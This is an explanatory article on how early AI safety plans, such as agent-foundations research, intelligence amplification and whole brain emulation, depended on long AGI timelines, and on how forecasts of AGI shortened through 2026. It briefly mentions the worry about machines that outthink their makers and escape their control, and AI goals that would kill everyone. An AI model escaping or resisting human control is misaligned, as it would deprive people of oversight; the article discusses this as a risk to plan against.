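# How early AI safety plans relied on long timelines, and what became of them

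## What does it mean for a safety plan to depend on a timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Between 2000 and 2020, a small group of researchers made plans for surviving its arrival. Some hoped to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone built AGI. Others wanted to raise human intelligence, build a community of careful thinkers, or develop a mathematical theory of reasoning machines. Many of these plans needed decades, so their usefulness depended on when AGI would arrive.

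The problem behind all of them is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Early writers called the goal "Friendly AI". They held that a machine's skill at reaching goals is no evidence that the goals are good, so a team could learn to build a very capable system long before anyone knew how to give it acceptable aims. In *AI the problem with solutions* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2011 to 2015, described a race between research on safety and research on capabilities, with capabilities ahead. He expected this because a team that does not care which goals its machine pursues can skip part of the work, which makes unfriendly AI easier to build. Other researchers reply that people will learn most about alignment by studying capable systems once they exist. If they are right, early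 decades of preparation help little, and most of the useful work falls in the final few years.

The date of AGI also depends on what one counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and the field has no generally accepted test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) adds that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The early planners worried about machines that outthink their makers and escape their control, so the deadline for their plans is the last moment at which a finished plan could still change how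 such machines turn out. Someone can therefore agree with Huang without concluding that it is too late for every unfinished plan.

Most of the plans came from three overlapping groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to hasten smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, it turned to alignment around 2003, focused mainly on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, and moved in 2013 to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should infer, decide and modify itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that it began with three salaried researchers besides its director. It studied human enhancement and global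 catastrophes before AI became a main subject around 2011. The third group was LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 from his posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog with ties to FHI, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it as one of MIRI's main sources of recruits.

### The lead-time test

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People often summarise theirs by its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A plan's lead time is the number of years from its start until it can affect how AGI turns out.

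Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources, gives a general rule for combining the two. Take each possible date, multiply its probability by the good that the strategy would do if AGI came then, and compare strategies on the result. (Forethought dates its scenarios by the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower event than AGI.) Now let T be the number of years until AGI and L the plan's lead time. If T is no greater than L, the plan does no good, because AGI arrives before the plan can matter. If T is greater than L, the plan does some good, up to a maximum E. Adding up over all dates gives a ceiling:

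value of the plan ≤ P(T > L) × E

Here P(T > L) is the probability that AGI arrives after the lead time has run out. The formula gives only an upper bound on a plan's chance of success, because a plan can finish on time and still fail, or succeed so late that nobody adopts the result. It also underestimates plans that deliver benefits in stages. A training programme that needs twenty years to build a research field will have produced some researchers after five, so it is fairer to split the programme into parts and give each its own lead time.

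The value of a slow safety plan depends on when AGI is expected to arrive. Suppose a plan takes thirty years and, once complete, cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. One forecaster gives AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. Her median is 69 years away, and she gives the plan a 74 per cent chance (0.99 to the thirtieth power) of finishing first, so for her it is worth at most 7.4 points. A second forecaster puts the yearly chance at 7 per cent. His median is a little under ten years away, and he gives the plan an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, so for him it is worth at most 1.1 points.

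Timelines can also change which plan someone should prefer. Suppose a modest project needs only five years and would cut the risk by two points. The first forecaster can expect it to cut the risk by at most 1.9 points, and the second by at most 1.4. She should favour the thirty-year plan by a wide margin, and he should favour the modest project, even though they agree on what each would achieve if it finished in time.

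Forecasters with the same median can value a long plan differently. A third forecaster might think that current methods will either succeed soon or stall for a long time. He could share the second forecaster's median of about ten years and still put 30 per cent of his probability beyond year thirty, which would make the long plan worth up to three points to him. The value of continuing a plan also depends on how much of it is left. Someone who began a thirty-year plan in 2010 had fourteen years left in 2026, so the decision whether to continue depends on the chance of fourteen more years without AGI, and the years already spent matter only through the work they produced.

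### Three ways to depend on time

Some plans need many years in sequence, and extra money or staff cannot shorten them much. Suppose a theory requires 600 person-years of work, and forty of those years must follow one another because each result supplies the concepts for the next. Even 600 researchers could not finish it in under forty years. Plans that rely on embryo selection face a stricter limit, because a child chosen for its genes needs about twenty-five years to grow up and start doing research, and better tools cannot shorten that wait. The time a theory needs is less certain, because nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take, and better tools may speed up each one.

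Other plans depend on another technology arriving first. They apply differential technological development, which *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes as holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The main example among the early plans is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person does. The lead time for such a plan is itself a guess, so the test compares two uncertain dates, when the other technology arrives and when AGI does. The dates may also be linked. Detailed knowledge of the brain could help people build AGI, in which case money spent on emulation brings both dates nearer, and progress in AI could help neuroscientists develop emulation sooner. A planner who treats the two dates as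 independent can badly overestimate or underestimate the chance that emulation comes first.

A third group of plans needs people to change their minds or acquire skills. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, thought that a strategy requiring majority support can sometimes work for people who have decades, since they must build a movement and then win a political fight. According to Forethought, outreach to school and university students is much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if that takes until 2035 or 2045. The same applies to backing candidates for junior office, who need time to rise to influential posts. These lead times are the least predictable, because events can shorten them. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, MIRI's staff found that the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than the staff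 had expected. Persuasion may become faster as AGI approaches, but there will also be less time left for it.

Many plans combine these needs, and then the lead times add up. For example, a plan might aim to raise intelligence through genetics so that the resulting people can solve alignment. If the technique takes ten years to develop, the children take twenty-five to grow up, and their research takes another ten, the plan takes forty-five years, assuming parents want the technique as soon as it exists.

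### The plans on offer

Around 2013 Muehlhauser listed six possible "best current options" for raising the odds of Friendly AI, and left room for more. The list is a good overview of the field at that time. The right-hand column below, which is not his, applies the distinctions just made.

| Option | What Muehlhauser had in mind | What it mainly waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research on Friendly AI | Keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself; sound methods of decision; ways for an AI to work out good values without a finished list of them. MIRI did most of this work. | Years in sequence |
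| Strategy research | Looking for better options than the others on the list, or better versions of them. FHI did most of this work. | Little in itself, but its findings need time to use |
| Intelligence amplification | Speeding up technologies that make people smarter, such as the genetics of cognition, so that smarter people can work on Friendly AI | Another technology, then years in sequence |
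| Whole brain emulation | Getting accurate emulations before AGI, without first giving AI builders the means to make dangerous brain-like machines | Another technology |
| Better institutions | Improving politics and science so that the world handles AGI more wisely; he suggested prediction markets, where people bet on future events | Persuasion |
| Capacity-building | Enlarging the rationality community, the groups working on existential risk, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources | Persuasion and training |

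The list depends on a long timeline. Muehlhauser asked readers to suppose that "within the next couple centuries" the world would probably settle into one of four stable states: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to prevent AGI. The phrase is an outer limit, not his best guess at the date, but a planner who thinks in centuries has reason to keep a forty-year project on the list. People generally expected longer timelines before ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that even proponents of "short timelines" then spoke of perhaps ten or twenty years.

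Muehlhauser also estimated that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right problems and did not have to race against the builders of unfriendly AI. If AGI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, there is a 61 per cent chance of having at least 50 years before it arrives and a 22 per cent chance of having at least 150. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of having at least 50 years is below 3 per cent. The research would then be very unlikely to finish in time at the pace he expected, and its supporters would have to find a faster method or a way to delay AGI. His six options did not include delay, although his fourth stable state, the global government, amounts to a permanent halt.

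### Revised, abandoned or defended

As forecasts shortened, the people behind these plans had three broad responses open to them, and each leaves different evidence.

A plan counts as revised if its supporters kept the aim but changed the method, the scope or the expected lead time. For example, they might settle for a less complete result that takes less work and could arrive sooner, or count on AI tools to speed up the remaining work.

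A safety plan counts as abandoned if its leaders stopped giving it their main effort and said, or showed by moving staff and money, that they no longer expected it to work. Others may continue the work, so the label applies only to those leaders at a particular date.

A plan counts as defended if its supporters knew of the shorter forecasts, continued anyway and gave a reason. They might believe that the forecasts are wrong, that the plan is worth pursuing in case AGI comes late, even if that is less likely, or that governments will halt AI development and so allow more time.

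People also drop plans for reasons that have little to do with time. MIRI gave up its founding aim because Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that a research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser says he moved from strategy to technical research at the start of that year because he thought that nobody else would begin the technical work and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it. FHI closed for an outside reason. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that it closed on 16 April 2024 with a statement that referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty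 of Philosophy.

The best evidence that a plan changed because time was short is its supporters saying so. In its 2024 update, MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time unless policy gave it longer. Without such a statement, one can check whether the change followed a shift in the supporters' forecasts, and whether colleagues with longer timelines continued the work. Even then, the reasons are sometimes mixed. FHI wound down its work on cognitive enhancement from about 2010, and Sandberg explained that the field's likely impact "over the coming years" had come to look minor compared with AI and global catastrophes. That is partly a judgement about speed and partly one about importance, and he does not say how much each mattered.

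## How did forecasts of AGI change between 2000 and 2026?

Until about 2022, most people who studied the question thought AGI had about an even chance of arriving by around the middle of the century. Forecasts then shortened quickly, and in November 2026 one prominent group expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Other forecasts changed much less, and an expert panel polled in spring 2026 still gave a median of 2050.

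### Before large language models

Early forecasts came mainly from individuals. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, basing the date on the falling price of computing power. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of MIRI were more cautious. Their paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) argued only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. A year later, in "When Will AI Be Created?", Muehlhauser wrote that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. With that much uncertainty, a forty-year plan had a fair chance of finishing before AI arrived.

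Surveys from those years gave similar dates. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and first published the results in 2016 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom 2025). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

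In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Many researchers had expected that to take years longer. Later that year the research group AI Impacts ran its first survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that these surveys define the milestone more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2061.

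AlphaGo seems to have had little effect on researchers' long-range forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that found no significant change since 2016. Among those who answered both times, the forecast date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. In 2017, by contrast, MIRI's leaders increased the weight they put on AGI arriving before 2035.

### How the biological anchors method works

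The most detailed long forecast was Ajeya Cotra's "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors" (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

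The "anchors" are biological quantities used to estimate how much computation might be enough. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (some thirty years) to become a skilled adult, then a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10^41 operations. She put most of her probability in between, on neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain.

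The computation needed to train such a network depends heavily on how long it must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a research project may get none for months. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for feedback after seconds or minutes, to which she gave 20 per cent of her probability, after hours or days (30 per cent), and after months or years (15 per cent). She gave 5 per cent to the lifetime anchor, 10 per cent to the evolution anchor, and 10 per cent to an estimate that bases the network's size on the amount of information in the human genome. She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

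Three trends then turn an amount of computation into a date. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, cheaper chips reduce its price, and companies spend more. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is

P(C × a(t) ≤ S(t) × h(t))

where C is the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020, a(t) is the fraction still needed after algorithms improve, S(t) is what a developer will spend on its largest training run, and h(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation halves about every two and a half, and that spending doubles about every two until it reaches a ceiling set by the size of the economy. Her median came out at about 2050, with roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

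This calculation depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Under Cotra's assumptions, the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles about 1.3 times a year. If the required training run is ten billion times too expensive today, it becomes affordable in about 26 years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic progress had halved the computation language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Changing only that rate shortens the wait to about 14 years.

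In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 and raised her probability for transformative AI by 2036 to 35 per cent. She now thought that AI could transform the world by automating AI research, which requires less than automating everything. She also found it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough, so she gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. In a November 2023 discussion, she gave a median of 13 years for AI that could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time.

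Critics of the method disagree about which way it errs. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is little guide to a machine that works differently, and he suspected that AGI would come sooner than 2050. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks the method can make AGI look too close. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he accepts that with enough computation people could eventually rerun something like evolution and get AGI. But he expects a first attempt to produce almost nothing, because nobody knows how to set up a simulated world in which intelligence would evolve. Evolution also took a very long series of steps, one after another, and finding shortcuts would require new ideas. He thinks AGI depends on more than computation, and that the supply of people with deep new ideas about intelligence has grown far more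 slowly than computation has.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, learned many skills that its developers had not trained for separately, mainly because it was larger than its predecessor. Cotra's report assumed that more computation would keep producing more capable systems, and GPT-3 was evidence for this. But when AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, their combined forecast for AGI was still 2060.

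ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. When AI Impacts repeated the survey that October, with 2,778 respondents, the date for even odds had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Predictions for particular tasks changed much less. The expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and most of the tasks that were also in the 2016 survey still had later dates than in 2016.

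In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The median estimate was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6, and one researcher estimated 52. Some staff had been surprised by how good GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and now found it more plausible that AGI would need few or no further advances in algorithms. Many of the early plans needed about thirty years, and MIRI no longer thought it likely that AGI was at least that far away.

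Forecasts on Metaculus changed the most. In 2020, forecasters there expected AGI in about fifty years, and by early 2025 their median was around 2031. Their question defines AGI as a single system that can pass a long Turing test against expert judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, write code and assemble a complicated model car. An AI that could automate most office work would therefore not count as AGI if it could not assemble the car.

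### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that made very short timelines widely known. It describes how AI systems might automate AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but many readers mistook it for their median. Their medians were somewhat later, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

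The group's forecasts lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in 2026. At publication, Lifland's median forecast for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030. By the end of the year, he didn't expect even an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, until early 2032. A company has an automated coder when it would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After news articles reported the later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to what they saw as misunderstandings of how far their forecasts had moved.

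Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, then improved faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. The evaluation group METR measures these agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

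By August the group preferred the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. But the current uplift is hard to measure, and he thought it might be as low as 1.04, given the results of a METR study. Starting from 1.04, it would take almost nine doublings, and the date would move to 2030.

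The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would prefer a staff made up only of AI researchers to a team of the world's best human ones. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

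These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They also rest heavily on one estimate for one company, and the share of the speed-up due to AI was a guess. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high, and Lifland and colleagues could not yet explain the gap. Several simpler methods give broadly similar dates, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though some rely on AI companies' reports of their own productivity.

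### Who had been too slow?

Forecasters outside this group disagreed widely in 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, compares several. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a median of 2050. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human would cost.

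In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI careers and forecasts and sits on the institute's panel, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

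Forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, run in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

This record is a reason to put less trust in the panel's forecast of 2050, since its members answered before that autumn's results and had predicted slower progress than occurred on several questions now settled. It does not show that 2027 is right. Most of the questions Todd scored concern benchmarks or company revenue, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. *AI 2027* also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026),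 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75. By August their group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent.

### How much the wording matters

The table lists the main forecasts with the event each one concerns. Few of the medians can be compared directly.

| When | Who answered | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
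| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | About 2050 |
| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| August 2022 | Ajeya Cotra | Same as 2020 | About 2040 |
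| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| Autumn 2023 | Most MIRI researchers | AGI as defined on Metaculus | About 2032 |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus forecasters | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, coding and robotics | About 2031 |
| Spring 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AI beats the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Authors of AI 2027 and colleagues | A company would replace all its human researchers with AI | 2027 |

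Small changes in wording can move an answer by decades, even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think harder about obstacles.

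The form of the question also affects the forecast. Some respondents were given a probability and asked for a year ("when will there be a 50 per cent chance?"), while others were given a year and asked for a probability. For the same event, the first form gave even odds in 17 years and the second in 34. Analysts must also fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps need judgement. The 2016 result appears as 2061 in one paper and 2058 in another.

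The 2023 survey supports any date from 2040 to 2116, depending on which of these answers one uses. Someone planning a thirty-year project would probably abandon it if they relied on the earliest date and start it if they relied on the latest. The change between surveys is more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations both became much earlier.

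Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about their field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Staff at AI companies and the public differ more widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but 39 per cent of American adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff know more about the newest systems than almost anyone, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job there.

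### The case against confident short timelines

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen, the critic of the evolution anchor, gave a median of about 2075 for AGI. He put the chance of AGI at 3 to 10 per cent within the next ten to fifteen years and at another 40 to 45 per cent in the 45 years after that, but stressed that these numbers were rough. He based them on the view that language models have fixed and partial concepts. He thought that a model can combine concepts in new ways but cannot rework them to fit a new situation, and that it soon meets analogies that a person could use but it cannot. He also thought that models need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. When a student talks well about an area of mathematics, we infer that she could recognise its structures somewhere new, but Benson-Tilsen thought it a mistake to infer the same about a model.

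In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI and gave about a 50 per cent chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski admitted that his timeline had tended to depend on whom he had talked to last. Talking to Benson-Tilsen could lengthen it to decades, and talking to Kokotajlo could shorten it to a few years. Demski first argued that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be odd for progress to stop at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be odd, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that the reply defeated the argument as he had stated it.

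Demski then offered a better argument. A model that only imitates human text can get only about as good as its data, but AI companies had already raised that limit twice by changing how they trained models. First they trained models on human ratings of their answers, which requires people to recognise a good answer but not to write one. Then they let models reason at length about problems with answers that a computer can check, and trained them on the reasoning that succeeded. Demski saw no reason to think these changes would be the last.

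Another participant, Mateusz, objected that this was whack-a-mole, because Demski could name a fix for each weakness that anyone pointed out, but there would always be weaknesses that nobody had noticed yet. Demski answered that developers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that they do not need to fix everything, since an AI good enough at AI research could find the remaining fixes itself.

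Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed in 2025 that models did poorly on new and creative problems. Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, and that newer models only made the error harder to find. They disagreed about whether this would last. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified the belief that models that had mastered so many familiar tasks would soon master unfamiliar ones, and complained that few people with short timelines would answer explicitly.

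Fifteen months later, in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, open since 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems that experts believe have no fast solution. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so the kind of error that Demski used to find cannot go unnoticed. In "The Mathocalypse" (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

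That is strong evidence against part of what Benson-Tilsen claimed. He calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrives at it without copying it, and he holds that every truly new idea is originary. If the construction is as new as Moshkovitz says, then by Benson-Tilsen's definition a machine had an originary idea, on a problem that specialists had failed to solve for more than twenty years. The limit he described was supposed to lie well within what people can do, but in mathematics it does not.

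The proof does not refute other parts of his position. It does not show that models learn from as little data as people do, or that a model can keep a new concept and develop it over years of work. Mathematics also suits the training method Demski described unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. Success in mathematics may not carry over to problems where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one. Early alignment research was full of such problems, and researchers were often unsure what a solution would look like.

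He could also repeat his 2023 reply that when a machine does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. That was reasonable for essays and exam questions, but it is less convincing for a famous open problem, and if he gave the same reply to every new success, nothing could count against his view. His forecast has not failed yet, since a median of 2075 allows for AGI in the 2030s, but he based his low probability for these years on a weakness that has since shrunk a great deal.

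Even people close to the AI 2027 group think AGI could arrive late. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, defines AGI as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead still saw a 20 per cent chance that there would be no automated coder by January 2035, though in November he and the others moved their forecasts earlier.

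A plan that began in 2026 and needed twenty years would finish in 2046. It would have about a one in four chance of being ready before AGI on Alexander's figures, and a better than even chance on the expert panel's median of 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord advises planners to take a broad range of dates like this seriously. Plans that wait for another technology also depend on when that technology arrives, and those forecasts have changed as well.

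## Why did some planners want brain emulation to come before AI?

Some planners hoped that the first machines as capable as people would be emulations of human brains. An emulation of a careful, decent researcher would already have human values, so nobody would need to write them into a machine, and on fast hardware it could do centuries of alignment research in months. They were much less sure that emulation could arrive before AGI. In a 2014 model, the median date for emulation was 2064, while experts at the time gave AGI even odds of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050.

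### How to copy a brain

In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop in Oxford on what it would take to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. To run an old game on a new computer, a programmer must reproduce how the old machine handled instructions, but need not know what the game is about. Similarly, an emulation would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

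The work has three stages. Technicians would first preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Workshop participants thought the images would have to show details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Software would then line up the images, trace every nerve cell, find the synapses where cells connect, and estimate how each cell behaves. Electron microscopes show shapes well but little chemistry, and nobody knew how much of a synapse's behaviour one could infer from its shape. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

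The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from broad mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most workshop participants expected to need level 4, 5 or 6, though two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. For each level, the roadmap estimates the computing power needed and when a million dollars would buy it.

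| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron, its connections and when it fires | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also the currents and voltages across cell membranes | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |

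The earlier dates assume that computing gets ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later dates assume every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary machines. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 or 19 years sooner and afford level 5 between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. These dates account only for computing power, and the scanning and neuroscience would have to be ready too. Brain emulation also depends on fine detail not mattering below some level. If individual molecules can change what a person thinks, emulation may never be practical.

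Sandberg and Bostrom gave scientific, economic and philosophical reasons for studying emulation, and the workshop deliberately left its social effects aside. But they noted that emulation had a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. This advantage would appeal to anyone planning decades ahead.

### Four thousand years in four

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman, Salamon presented emulation as a safety plan. Like Muehlhauser, she assumed the world would eventually settle into a stable state, whether through totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) with or without human control. A world with emulations would not be stable, because emulated researchers could build AGI faster than biological ones. But she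 thought a period of emulation would probably improve the odds of a controlled outcome.

Salamon argued that someone who designs an AI from scratch must choose its goals from an enormous range, and that pursuing most of them with great power would kill everyone. An emulation would copy a particular person, including their goals. She considered emulations a relatively known quantity, though she did not think that copying a person made them safe. She said that emulations care about us "maybe", and showed a picture of marching soldiers. But people already know a lot about human psychology, so before the technology exists they could decide whom to copy and what rules the copies should live under. Preparing for an AI is harder when nobody has seen its design.

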